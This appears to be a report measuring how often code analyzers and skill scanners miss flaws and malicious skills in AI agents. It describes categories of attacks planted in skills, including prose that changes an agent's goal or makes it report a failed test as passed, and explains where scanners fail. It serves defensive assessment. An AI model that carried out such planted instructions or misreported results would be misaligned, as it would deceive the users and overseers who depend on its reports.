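| Threat | Rule | The scanner has a rule for every threat on the company's list, but half of the rules time out on a long script. |
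| Behaviour | Code | Testers watch the agent complete every release task on their list, but a script that runs only after a failed release never starts. |

A static scan can catch a problem only if it reads the right file, has a suitable rule and finishes running it. If each of these holds for 80% of problems, independently of the others, the scan can catch at most 51%. Registries often publish only whether a scan took place. Xiong and Zhang found that each of ClawHub's three scanners had a usable result for at least 97% of listed skills. But in the small pool they checked against human judgement, one scanner flagged only about 22% of the skills that warranted review.

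Behaviour coverage is the hardest to state, because nobody can list everything an agent might do. A tester can report what share of a written list of tasks and conditions the scan covered, but that figure depends on who wrote the list.

### Code coverage and the faults that tests find

Most research on coverage concerns code coverage in tests that run a program. Low coverage is a bad sign, because a test can't reveal a fault in code it never runs. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether high coverage is a good sign.

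The older results conflict. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises two studies by Kochhar and colleagues. In one, coverage had a moderate correlation with test effectiveness in one large system and a strong correlation in another. The other, of 100 open-source Java projects, found no significant link between a project's coverage and the number of bugs that appeared after release. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes reported that much of the apparent benefit of coverage came from the size of the test set. Larger sets cover more code and catch more faults, and the link with coverage largely disappeared when the researchers compared sets of equal size.

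*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) revisits the question for tests written by language models. In the study, 11 models in 13 settings wrote tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Each model worked once from the repaired code and once from the buggy code, and together they wrote 101,123 tests.

When the models worked from repaired code, those whose tests covered more branches (the alternative paths at each decision in the code) also caught more bugs. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, and it stayed about the same for sets of five or ten tests, but it was based on only 13 data points. Among tests from the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the models worked from buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection in every comparison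 the researchers made.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference partly to models that mistake a bug for intended behaviour. One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text with the same contents as equal, even when the program stored them as different types. The buggy version returned "not equal", and a model that saw this version wrote a test requiring that result. Such a test runs the faulty code, adds to coverage and passes because of the fault. The company doesn't know whether its agent's code is sound, so high coverage from tests that a model wrote by reading that code should do little to reassure it.

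Coverage also stops being informative when it is high for nearly every test set. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most test sets covered close to 100% of lines, but the share of planted faults they detected varied widely. The correlation between line coverage and the share of faults detected was only 0.11.

Much of an agent's program is prose, and *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) studies how much of a prompt, rather than code, a set of tests covers. With sets of three tests for short programming tasks, going from no coverage to full coverage on one benchmark raised the chance of detecting a fault by 39 percentage points when one language model measured the coverage. The increase was 15 points when another model measured it. On a second benchmark, the gains were 7 and 9 points. The gains shrank or vanished with larger test sets,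 and nobody has yet shown that the method works for an agent's standing instructions.

### A checklist for reading a clean report

Some tools already report much of what an assessor needs. GitHub's *tool status page* for CodeQL shows error messages, the rules used and a list of the files analysed. Its headline percentage is easy to misread because CodeQL counts a file as scanned even if it processed only some of the lines. GitHub's *about the tool status page* explains that the percentage also takes account of excluded paths, so excluding a folder in the settings need not lower it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Source code not scanned* tells teams to compare the number of files scanned with the number present and investigate any gap.

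An assessor should record anything the scan couldn't read as unknown, not clean. Xiong and Zhang did this when they searched skills for signs of powerful capabilities, such as running shell commands. For 851 skills with missing or unreadable instructions, they recorded every capability as unknown, not absent. An assessor who follows the same rule leaves the starting probability unchanged for whatever the scan did not examine.

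A clean result also becomes less relevant with time. The company may update the model or the skill, and some skills download new instructions while they run. The scanner may also work less well on newer code. When Tang and colleagues compared the same projects across years, CodeQL's 2024 release had a lower average F1 on the later code at every gap from one to nine years. Two Infer releases showed the opposite, so there is no standard period for which a scan stays valid.

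The right-hand column shows how the company might fill in the checklist for one static scan of its release skill.

| Item | What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Version scanned | Version and digital fingerprint of the scanned copy, compared with the installed copy | Version 1.4 in both; fingerprints match |
| Files parsed | Files read fully, partly and not at all, compared with all files present | 9 fully, 1 partly, 2 not at all; unread parts unknown |
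| Rules run | Rules that finished, the version of the rule set and any rules switched off | 118 of 120 finished; none switched off |
| Timeouts and errors | Every rule or file that did not finish, even under a "success" status | 2 rules timed out on the longest script; unknown for those rules |
| Content types skipped | Formats that the scanner can't read, such as archives, images or compiled programs | 1 archive and 1 compiled program; both unknown |
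| Layers never observed | Parts of the agent outside the scan, such as the model, its permissions and its behaviour in use | Model, permissions and behaviour; all unknown |
| Changes since the scan | Updates to the skill, model, tools, settings or scanner rules, and anything downloaded at run time | Model updated 6 days later; combined behaviour unknown |

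## Measuring how often static analyzers miss flaws in agent code

A static analyzer can miss flaws even when it scans every file and runs every rule. Researchers measure how often this happens by running analyzers on software whose flaws are already known. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, did this for OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. Two standard analyzers missed 78% and 86% of the known flaws in its framework code, so a clean result from either would have been weak evidence that the code was sound. They missed so many largely because their rules are written for web applications rather than agents.

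### How taint analysis works

Most research analyzers find security flaws by following data through a program. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 static security analyzers and found that 169 work this way, mostly through taint analysis, which tests whether data from an untrusted source can reach a dangerous operation without passing a check.

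The invented company's agent might contain these three lines, which label a software release:

```
reply = model.ask("What is the version number of this release?")
version = reply.strip()
run_shell("git tag " + version)
```

The model should answer with something like 1.4.0, and the last line tells the shell to attach that label to the release. Nothing checks the answer, though. A shell treats some characters as the start of a new command, so an answer with extra text in it could make the computer do more than label a release. A taint analyzer would find this flaw in five steps:

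1. It turns the code into a graph that shows how values move between statements and functions.
2. It marks the output of every *source* on its list as tainted. If `model.ask` is on the list, `reply` is tainted.
3. It follows the *path* of the tainted value. `strip` only removes spaces at the ends, so `version` is tainted too, and so is the command that contains it.
4. It removes the mark if the value passes through a *sanitizer*, which is a check or conversion that makes the data safe. This code has none.
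5. It reports a finding if a tainted value reaches a *sink*, which is a dangerous operation on its list. Here the sink is `run_shell`.

If a programmer adds a check that rejects everything except digits and dots, and the analyzer recognises it, the next scan will correctly come back clean. The scan could also come back clean with the flaw still in place.

One reason analyzers miss flaws is that they don't recognize a source of untrusted data. Analyzers developed for web applications treat browser requests as untrusted, but their lists of sources may not include a model's replies. In that case, the analyzer never marks `reply` as untrusted and reports nothing. Zhang and colleagues argue that an analyzer for agents should also treat retrieved documents, tool outputs, stored memories, skill descriptions and workspace files as sources.

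A framework call that the analyzer doesn't model can also hide the flaw. Suppose the last line were `agent.call_tool("tag_release", version)`. The framework looks up the tool by name at runtime, and the tool's code, perhaps in another file, runs the shell command. Without a model of `call_tool`, the analyzer can't trace `version` from this call to the shell command.

A skill can produce the same behaviour without containing any code. Its instructions might be "Ask for the version number, then create the tag." The model then writes the shell command itself, so no line of the skill inserts the reply into a command. The framework does contain a line that passes the model's commands to the shell, but the agent is meant to run such commands. An analyzer that flagged that line would flag it for safe and dangerous skills alike.

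### Why no analyzer can be right about every program

Better lists and models would fix the first two of these misses, but no analyzer can be right about every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. If some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no automatic procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

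Suppose an analyzer could always determine whether a program will ever send unchecked text to the shell. Take any program P that doesn't use the shell, and write a second program that runs P to the end and then sends unchecked text to the shell. The second program has the flaw exactly when P finishes. We could therefore use the analyzer to determine whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

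No analyzer can catch every flaw, raise no false alarms and always finish without human help, so designers have to give up at least one of these. An analyzer that treats a whole list of values as tainted because one item is tainted will raise false alarms. If it ignores code that a program generates while running, it will miss flaws there. Of the 99 papers in Hermann and colleagues' survey that discussed limitations, 52 mentioned approximations, 29 unsupported language features and 21 dynamic features. Other designers give up automation and rely on an expert to write down what each function should do.

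*A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) cites earlier research in which developers expected a false-positive rate below 20%. This expectation gives designers of static analyzers a reason to accept more missed flaws in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Rice's theorem doesn't imply any particular rate of missed flaws. An analyzer could still be right about every program a particular company writes. Many of the misses researchers have counted have more ordinary causes, such as an incomplete list of sources.

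### The record on ordinary software

Few analyzers come with a published miss rate. Of the 246 papers in Hermann and colleagues' survey, only 39 report recall, also called sensitivity. More of them, 182, show that the tool can find some flaws, and 147 discuss no limitations. Recall is probably reported so rarely because measuring it requires software with known flaws, and many authors tested their tools on programs they had chosen themselves, with no record of the flaws in them.

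Independent comparisons have found that static analyzers miss many real vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six analyzers on C programs with 192 real vulnerabilities. The analyzers missed between 47% and 80% of them. Combinations of analyzers missed between 30% and 69%, but flagged about 15 percentage points more functions. *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested seven free tools on 165 real vulnerabilities, and all seven together missed 70.9%. The tools often had rules for the types of flaw they missed, so a long list of supported flaws is poor evidence that a tool will find them.

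Those tools are several years old, but more recent results are not always better. In *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that CodeQL's built-in queries missed 95 of 132 Java vulnerabilities, or 72%.

Test sets built from publicly recorded vulnerabilities may make analyzers look worse than they are, because those vulnerabilities have usually escaped whatever checks the developers ran before release. If an analyzer catches an easy flaw while a programmer is still writing the code, that flaw never enters the public record, so the test set doesn't count it as a success. According to Hassler and colleagues, Meta reports that static analysis accounts for 70% of the vulnerabilities it discovers internally, which is compatible with a high miss rate on the flaws that remain. The published miss rates are probably too high for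 code that nobody has scanned before. They are a better guide to a released agent, whose developers may have already run the same tools.

Tests on artificial flaws have the opposite bias. Lipp and colleagues note that many of these tests report detection rates of around 80%, because the flaws are often small changes to a single instruction. A detection rate that a vendor measured on artificial flaws is therefore likely to be higher than the tool's rate on real code.

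Li, Yao and colleagues also looked into why analyzers miss flaws. Their system, MoCQ, has a language model write queries for existing analyzers, test them on known flaws and revise the ones that fail. Using another analyzer, Joern, they compared MoCQ's queries with ones by human experts on 343 vulnerabilities from projects that weren't used to develop MoCQ's queries. The expert queries missed 121 (35%), MoCQ's missed 74 (22%), and the two sets together missed 51 (15%). On the same 132 Java vulnerabilities used to test CodeQL, Joern's expert queries missed 54 (41%) while CodeQL's built-in queries missed 95 (72%), so the miss rate depends heavily on the choice of analyzer and queries.

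The 74 misses had three kinds of cause:

- In 28 cases the query was incomplete. It lacked a source, often one from an outside library, or a dangerous operation.
- In 15 cases the analyzer could not work out which function a call would reach, as with `call_tool` in the example.
- In 31 cases the analyzer had wrong or imprecise information about the type of a value, such as whether it was text or a number.

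Better queries could fix only the first 28. The other 46 (62%) come from how the analyzer represents the program, so adding rules will not fix them.

In the study's Java tests, the researchers also ran CodeQL's built-in queries with added sources and sinks that a language model had identified for each project. The additions reduced misses from 95 to 64 but raised false alarms from 254 to 324.

Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another static analyzer. Hassler and colleagues ran five static analyzers and 13 fuzzers on more than 100 known flaws in C and C++ programs. The fuzzers mostly found the same flaws as each other, while the static analyzers found a nearly separate set. No single tool found a majority of the flaws.

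### Known flaws in an agent's framework code

Zhang and colleagues studied what they call an agent's runtime, the code that builds prompts, reads the model's output, calls tools, loads skills, writes memories and checks permissions. A flaw there can be serious even if the model and every skill are sound. For example, the runtime might execute a skill's setup script before checking whether the user has allowed it.

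The researchers built a test set, OpenClawBench, from the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. For each advisory, they looked for the change that fixed the flaw and downloaded the affected files from just before that change. They couldn't recover the fix for 130 advisories, and another 26 had no JavaScript or TypeScript code to scan, which left 446. They used the 229 advisories from before 1 April to write new rules for agents. They collected the other 217 only after the rules were final, and ran the test on them once.

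The standard tools were Semgrep Pro, with about 2,815 rules, and CodeQL, with 104 security queries. The researchers added 47 rules to Semgrep and 30 queries to CodeQL. The right-hand column of the table is based on a 30% probability of a flaw before the scan and the assumption that the scan never raises a false alarm, so it reflects the most that a clean result could lower that probability.

| Scan | Flaws detected, of 217 | Miss rate | Probability of a flaw after a clean scan, at best |
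|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, standard | 30 | 86% | 27% |
| Semgrep, standard | 47 | 78% | 25% |
| Both standard tools | 68 | 69% | 23% |
| Semgrep with agent rules | 145 | 33% | 12% |
| CodeQL with agent rules | 163 | 25% | 10% |

On this evidence, a company using the standard tools would have learned very little from a clean scan. A clean scan with the agent rules is much more informative, although none of the scans comes near a 1% limit from that starting point. Detection rates on the later advisories were within four percentage points of those on the earlier ones, so the rules did not detect only the flaws they were based on.

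Many of the new rules look for code that lacks a guard, such as a function that fetches a web address supplied by the model without checking where it leads. They work best when the flaw follows a recognisable pattern in the code. Of the 446 advisories, 15 involved symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Standard Semgrep detected none of these and standard CodeQL detected three, but each detected 13 with the agent rules.

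The agent rules do worse when the flaw is a gap in a policy. Some advisories concerned incomplete lists of forbidden items. The code that reads such a list looks the same whether or not the list is complete, so an analyzer can't find the omission unless someone specifies what the list should contain. With the agent rules, Semgrep detected 37.5% of these flaws and CodeQL detected 50%.

The measured detection rates could overstate how well the new rules work. An analyzer got credit for any finding in a file that the fix changed, even if the finding had nothing to do with the flaw. Tang, Zhang and Cai used similarly loose scoring, and their results barely differed between vulnerable and fixed code. Zhang and colleagues had no sound code for comparison, so the specificity of their rules is unknown. If CodeQL with the agent rules also flagged 10% of sound samples, a clean result would have a likelihood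 ratio of 0.28. If it flagged 60%, the ratio would be 0.62, and most of the benefit would be gone.

False alarms are a concern. On the whole OpenClaw repository as of June 2026, the Semgrep version produced 3,473 findings and the CodeQL version 3,756. A reviewer examined 25 from each, and only three in each sample were real examples of the pattern the rule describes. All six came from narrow rules, while the rules that fired most often produced none. On a project of this size, the company would never see a clean scan from the full set of rules. It could get one by switching off the broad rules, but the detection rate would then be lower than the one measured. If people dismissed findings by hand instead, any real flaws they dismissed by mistake would add to the miss rate.

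Code size also matters for the standard tools. The test samples held only the files that a fix had changed, which could have hidden paths through other files and made CodeQL look worse than it is. But when CodeQL ran on the whole repository, 21 of its 104 standard queries had not finished after four hours. One of these was the query for command injection, the type of flaw in the version-number example, so a clean report from the queries that finished would be no evidence about that type of flaw.

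The company should look up the miss rate for the flaw it cares about, because the overall rate can mislead. Each analyzer with agent rules detected six of the ten command-injection flaws among the later advisories. Of the 20 earlier ones, Semgrep detected 16 and CodeQL 18. A miss rate of 40% is therefore a better guess for this flaw than the 25% in the table, though ten cases are too few for a precise estimate.

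The table also treats the problem as a single flaw. If the code had five flaws and standard Semgrep missed each independently with a probability of 78%, it would miss all five only 29% of the time. A clean scan is better evidence against many flaws than against one. But similar flaws are not independent, because one missing rule can cause the scanner to miss all of them.

These results cover one agent and only the flaws that people had already found and disclosed. The remaining flaws may be harder to detect, and there may be many of them, since OpenClaw had 602 advisories in 105 days, or nearly six a day. For a project with that record, the probability that at least one exploitable flaw remains is close to 100% before any scan, and a clean scan would barely lower it at any of the miss rates in the table. A clean scan is more likely to affect confidence in a narrower claim, such as that text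 from the model can't reach the shell unchecked.

### Language models as code auditors

A language model can read a skill's prose as well as its code, and it doesn't depend on a fixed list of sources and sinks. It can still miss flaws, but there is less evidence about how often. Li, Yao and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, on their 343 vulnerabilities, giving it one file at a time and taking the majority verdict of three runs. It missed 158 (46%) and raised 182 false alarms. The researchers mainly blame the lack of information from other files.

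In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) let newer models explore whole programs. They chose four add-ons for the website software WordPress, each with one known vulnerability that they had confirmed was exploitable. Six models searched each add-on three times with each of five prompts, for a total of 60 attempts per model.

| Model | Attempts that found the known flaw |
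|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% |

The free edition of Semgrep found none of the four flaws, so the models did better than a standard analyzer here. We have some evidence of how often frontier models miss flaws, but it comes from only four flaws and from models of early 2026. Sixty attempts on four flaws are much less informative than attempts on 60 different flaws. The models found three of the four at least once, so we can be 95% confident only that they can find between about 19% and 99% of flaws of this kind. Two of the five prompts also named the type of flaw to look for, which generally helped. An auditor who doesn't know which type to look for would have to repeat the search for each one.

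No model found the remaining flaw in 90 attempts. The add-on cleaned text from visitors but then altered it in a way that undid the protection. In the logs, models that examined this code noted the cleaning and treated the text as safe, which in taint analysis would be accepting a sanitizer that didn't work. Some models may also have skipped the flaw because it required a setting that is off by default.

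Neef and colleagues did not have time to validate all of the more than 1,600 findings in the models' reports. They checked whether each report included the known flaw. Even if every other finding had been real, the miss rate would still be unknown, because nobody knows how many flaws the add-ons contain. Similarly, the 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities that MoCQ found in real software show that it can find flaws people have overlooked, but not how many it missed.

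A recall figure also depends on what it is measured against. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (Yohn, Flancher and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small open models had a recall of at most 25%, measured against the more serious findings of Bandit, a static analyzer for Python. The figure describes how often the models agreed with Bandit, which can itself miss flaws and raise false alarms.

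Neef and colleagues recommend running a model several times, since most of the models gave different answers on different runs. Repeated runs help less if a model tends to miss the same flaws each time. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the known flaw in 37% of attempts. If those misses were independent, three runs would all miss it only about 5% of the time. If instead the model always missed a quarter of the flaws and was equally good at finding each of the others, three runs would still miss about 25% of flaws, and further runs would hardly lower that figure.

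## Measuring how often scanners miss malicious skills

The miss rates given so far are for flaws that programmers left in code by accident. A malicious skill is harmful by design, and its author can put the harmful part in a script, in the instructions or partly in each. During 2026 several groups of researchers ran scanners on malicious skills they had collected, so assessors now have measured miss rates for the better-known scanners. The results vary enormously. In the broadest comparison, a clean result from one scanner divides the odds that a skill is malicious by almost 50, while a clean result from another slightly raises them.

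### How researchers built a test from working attacks

For that comparison, Guo and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. The malicious set includes their 703 skills from public sources and 27 from the scanners' own test files. Because a few campaigns dominate the public samples, the researchers generated the other 3,214 to cover a planned range of threats.

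Each attack is classified by where it sits, what it does and how it fits into the skill. Attacks in code have nine possible behaviours, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom, and four ways of entering the skill, which makes 36 combinations. Attacks in prose can have the same nine behaviours or six more that target the agent's reasoning, such as changing its goal, and the text can be placed in three ways, which makes 45. In mixed attacks, the instructions prepare something that a script then uses, which adds 9 × 3 = 27, for a total of 108.

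A language model generated each sample by adapting known malware or a known malicious prompt and writing it into an ordinary skill. A coding agent then used the skill in a sandbox while monitoring software recorded files, processes and network connections. The sample passed if this record contained evidence of the intended behaviour, or if a second language model reported at least 70% confidence that it had occurred. If the sample failed, the first model received feedback and tried again, up to a fixed limit. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Two researchers examined 300 of those and agreed that all were malicious and correctly labelled.

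Verification is stronger for malicious code than for prose attacks. Malicious code leaves traces that a rule can match, but a prose attack on the agent's reasoning may change only what the agent writes, so the evidence is mostly the second model's judgment. A prose attack also passed verification if the agent noticed it and refused, so some of these samples would not have harmed that agent.

The benign skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub and had already passed the registry's screening. That screening includes VirusTotal, which probably helps explain why VirusTotal raised only four false alarms in this test.

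### What each clean result is worth

Guo and colleagues report the number of misses and false alarms for each configuration. The two right-hand columns, which are not in their paper, come from applying the odds formula to those counts with a starting probability of 5%.

| Scanner | Miss rate | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability of malice after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
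| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 1.6% | 76.6% | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 7.3% | 63.4% | 0.11 | 0.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 13.4% | 84.5% | 0.16 | 0.8% |
| SkillScan-Security | 16.0% | 36.5% | 0.44 | 2.3% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static | 64.4% | 90.4% | 0.71 | 3.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 71.3% | 98.0% | 0.73 | 3.7% |
| VirusTotal | 78.4% | 99.9% | 0.79 | 4.0% |
| LLM Guard | 55.4% | 69.6% | 0.80 | 4.0% |
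| Sentry Skill Scanner, static | 71.3% | 86.3% | 0.83 | 4.2% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor, static | 81.4% | 94.3% | 0.86 | 4.3% |
| SkillScan | 85.5% | 93.9% | 0.91 | 4.6% |
| Skill Security Scan | 91.3% | 78.6% | 1.16 | 5.8% |

If 50 of 1,000 skills were malicious, VirusTotal would pass about 988 skills, including 39 malicious ones. Sentry's full mode would pass about 728, including only one malicious one.

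The top three scanners use a language model to read a skill's instructions together with its scripts. Two of them, Cisco's and AI-Infra-Guard, ran on GPT-5.4-mini, which also judged whether generated samples worked, so the test may favour them slightly. Sentry's scanner used a different model.

Skill Security Scan flagged 8.7% of the malicious skills and 21.5% of the benign ones, so a clean result from it raises the probability that a skill is malicious. The company still shouldn't reject a skill for passing, because the benign skills in this test were unusually popular, and less popular ones might pass more often than malicious skills do. It is safer to treat this scanner's clean result as no evidence either way.

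A clean result can be weak evidence of safety even when a scanner misses very few malicious skills. Guo and colleagues also tested tools made for other purposes, including DataSentinel, which detects malicious prompts. It missed only 12 of the 3,944 malicious skills (0.3%), but it also flagged all but 21 of the 4,000 benign ones. Since only 0.5% of benign skills passed, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.58.

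### Why the miss rate depends on the malicious skills in the test

VirusTotal missed 78% of the full collection but only 12% of the 703 public samples, a difference of 66 percentage points. In 609 of those 703, the attack delivered malware, typically by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware, and it missed only 4 of the 609. It missed 81 of the other 94. Its overall miss rate is an average of these two rates, weighted by how common each kind of attack is:

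**miss rate = (609 ÷ 703) × 0.7% + (94 ÷ 703) × 86% = 12%**

If the two kinds were equally common, the same scanner would miss about 43%. If a registry removed every skill that delivered malware and left the rest, the scanner would miss 86%. The company's miss rate could be close to 86% if its registry already removes whatever VirusTotal flags.

Even the 12% may understate how often scanners miss new malware. The researchers found many of the 703 skills through public security reports, so antivirus companies had time to add the files to their records before the test.

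At the other extreme, VirusTotal flagged none of the 91 malicious skill packages that Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) uploaded to it in *AgentTrap*. They had created 81 of the packages by adding attacks to popular harmless skills. For safety, they had also replaced dangerous destinations and real passwords with dummies, which left little for a malware lookup to match.

| Malicious skills tested | VirusTotal's miss rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability of malice after a clean result, from 5% |
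|---|---|---|---|
| 703 from public sources | 12% | 0.12 | 0.6% |
| 3,944 in the full collection | 78% | 0.79 | 4.0% |
| 91 in AgentTrap | 100% | 1.00 | 5.0% |

Other scanners' miss rates also changed between the full collection and the public samples, though not always in the same direction. Snyk's fell from 71% to 23%, while AI-Infra-Guard's rose from 13% to 26%.

Most scanners miss more attacks written in prose than in code. AI-Infra-Guard missed 0.8% of the code attacks and 25% of the prose attacks, so a clean result from it is about 30 times stronger evidence against malicious code than against malicious prose. Cisco's scanner missed 3.5% of the code attacks and 17% of the prose attacks when it used a language model, and its static version missed 53% and 81%. Sentry's full mode missed only 2.4% of the prose attacks.

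Guo and colleagues explain that ordinary skills, like malicious ones, give the agent a role, a goal and rules for answering. A scanner therefore has to judge whether those instructions serve the advertised task. This is especially hard when an attack inserts false or biased content into the agent's answers. AI-Infra-Guard missed 64% of such attacks, and Cisco's scanner, when used with a language model, missed 68%. A release skill could do serious damage this way by, for example, having the agent report that a failed test had passed.

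Scanners also tend to do well on tests their own developers designed. SkillFortify is a static scanner that compares what a skill can do with what it declares. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, tested it on 270 malicious and 270 benign skills from a benchmark built for the same paper. The scanner raised no false alarms, and its F1 score of 96.15% implies it missed 20 malicious skills, or 7.4%. A clean result would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.07.

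SkillFortify did far worse on skills from other sources. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public collections, removed duplicates and set three collections aside for testing. On those three, SkillFortify missed 75% of the malicious skills and flagged 50% of the benign ones, so a clean result was about 1.5 times as likely for a malicious skill as for a benign one (a likelihood ratio of 1.5). One of the three was SkillFortify's own benchmark, and its result was even worse with that one excluded. Cisco's static scanner missed 97.5% of the malicious skills and NVIDIA's SkillSpector missed all of them, so a clean result from either had a likelihood ratio of roughly 1. The test was hard on the scanners because they received only each skill's main instructions, without its scripts, and SkillSpector ran without its language model.

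The same study shows that unfamiliar sources can affect false alarms more than misses. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in skills. It flagged 9% of benign skills in a random sample from familiar collections and 62% in the three unfamiliar collections, where it still missed only 4.4% of malicious skills.

As with flaws in code, a company should look up the scanner's miss rate for the attacks that worry it, measured on skills the scanner's developers did not choose. Even that rate may be too low if attackers design their skills to get past the scanner.

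### Three scores for Cisco's scanner

Three studies from 2026 measured what share of malicious skills Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner catches with a language model switched on. Guo and colleagues report 92.7%, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues report 85% in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, and Yang, Fu and colleagues report 18% in *SkillGate*. The three studies configured and scored the scanner differently.

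| Study | Language model | What counted as flagged | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Likelihood ratio of any other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | The scanner's malicious verdict | 3,657 of 3,944 | 1,465 of 4,000 | 0.11 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | The scanner's "unsafe" verdict | 68 of 80 | 40 of 60 | 0.45 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | A finding rated "critical" | 27 of 150 | 11 of 1,500 | 0.83 |

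Both studies used GPT-5.4-mini, so the language model can't explain the gap between 92.7% and 18%. Much of the gap probably comes from the severity cut-off. Cisco's scanner rates each finding by severity, and Yang and colleagues counted only critical findings because that cut-off gave the scanner its best F1 score. A skill with several lesser findings therefore counted as a miss. A clean scan has no findings at all, so the relevant sensitivity is the share of malicious skills that get a finding of any severity. That share would be at least 18% and possibly much higher.

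Yang and colleagues also ran the scanner without a language model and reported the result at every cut-off, which shows how much the choice of cut-off matters on one set of skills.

| Lowest rating that counts as a flag | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Likelihood ratio of any other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Info | 82.0% | 86.5% | 1.33 |
| Low | 48.0% | 18.7% | 0.64 |
| Medium | 47.3% | 17.4% | 0.64 |
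| High | 6.7% | 1.3% | 0.95 |
| Critical | 4.7% | 0.6% | 0.96 |

If even an "info" note counts, the scanner flags benign skills slightly more often than malicious ones, so passing this strictest standard is no evidence that a skill is safe. If only serious findings count, nearly every malicious skill passes.

The results also depend on which skills are tested. Yang and colleagues used 150 handmade attacks, including several kinds that disguise their harmful content. With its language model on, the scanner separated these attacks poorly from benign skills across all cut-offs taken together, so lowering the cut-off alone would not have brought its results close to those in Guo and colleagues' test.

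The gap between 92.7% and 85% is much smaller. Truong-Le and colleagues tested only 80 malicious skills, so the true figure behind their 85% could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 91%, and they used a much smaller language model. Half of their malicious skills came from Guo and colleagues' collection. The false alarm rates differ more, at 67% of benign skills in their test compared with 37% in the other. Their scanner did better without the small model, missing 7 of 80 malicious skills and flagging 33 of 60 benign ones, which lowers the ratio for a clean result from 0.45 to 0.19.

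The "unsafe" verdict comes from the "is_safe" property in Cisco's sample code, and it does not always agree with the findings. One malicious skill was marked safe despite several medium-severity findings. A company that automates its checks needs to know whether "clean" means "is_safe" is true or the list of findings is empty.

A high detection rate can also mislead because a scanner may flag a malicious skill for the wrong reason. Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSECURER*, planted attacks in skills or took them from an existing benchmark, so they knew exactly which text was malicious. With Claude Sonnet 5 as its language model, Cisco's scanner flagged all 165 skills from the existing benchmark, but at least one finding pointed to the planted attack in only about 79% of them. For the rest, the scanner reported only other problems, such as missing metadata or an overly broad description.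 If a company fixed those problems and scanned again, it might get a clean result with the attack still in place.

Mecca and colleagues' own scanner located the attack in all 165 skills, and in all 180 that they created themselves. They had chosen the scanner's language model partly because it scored 100% on the same 165, so testing it on new attacks would be fairer.

### Static, dynamic and combined evidence

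Truong-Le and colleagues also measured how much running a skill improves detection over only reading it. They built a detector that uses language models to decide whether a skill is malicious, and varied the evidence it received about the same 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The detector always received the skill's contents. The static evidence came from about 58,700 pattern rules, and the dynamic evidence came from one sandbox run of up to five minutes.

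| Evidence | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability of malice after a clean result, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents only | 68% | 21 of 60 | 0.50 | 2.6% |
| Contents and static | 35% | 3 of 60 | 0.68 | 3.5% |
| Contents and dynamic | 79% | 5 of 60 | 0.23 | 1.2% |
| Contents, static and dynamic | 85% | 5 of 60 | 0.16 | 0.9% |

Static evidence alone doubled the detector's misses, from 26 to 52. The study does not establish why. The static rules came from general tools for finding malware and backdoors, and many attacks in skills would not match them. The detector may have treated the lack of serious matches as a sign of safety. When the detector also had dynamic evidence, the static findings helped it catch five more malicious skills, without missing any it had caught before or raising new false alarms.

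The 35% therefore doesn't apply to static scanners in general. The 79% also reflects more than what the researchers saw happen in the sandbox. Claude Opus 4.8, the agent that ran each skill, was told to skip dangerous steps and record what it skipped. Its notes gave the detector, which used smaller Qwen models, a second model's reading of the skill, and this may account for some of the improvement.

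Each skill also ran only once, so some triggers may never have fired. With 12 misses among 80 skills, the full detector's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 24%. Across that range, a clean result would lower a 5% starting probability that a skill is malicious to between 0.5% and 1.4%.

### What false alarms cost

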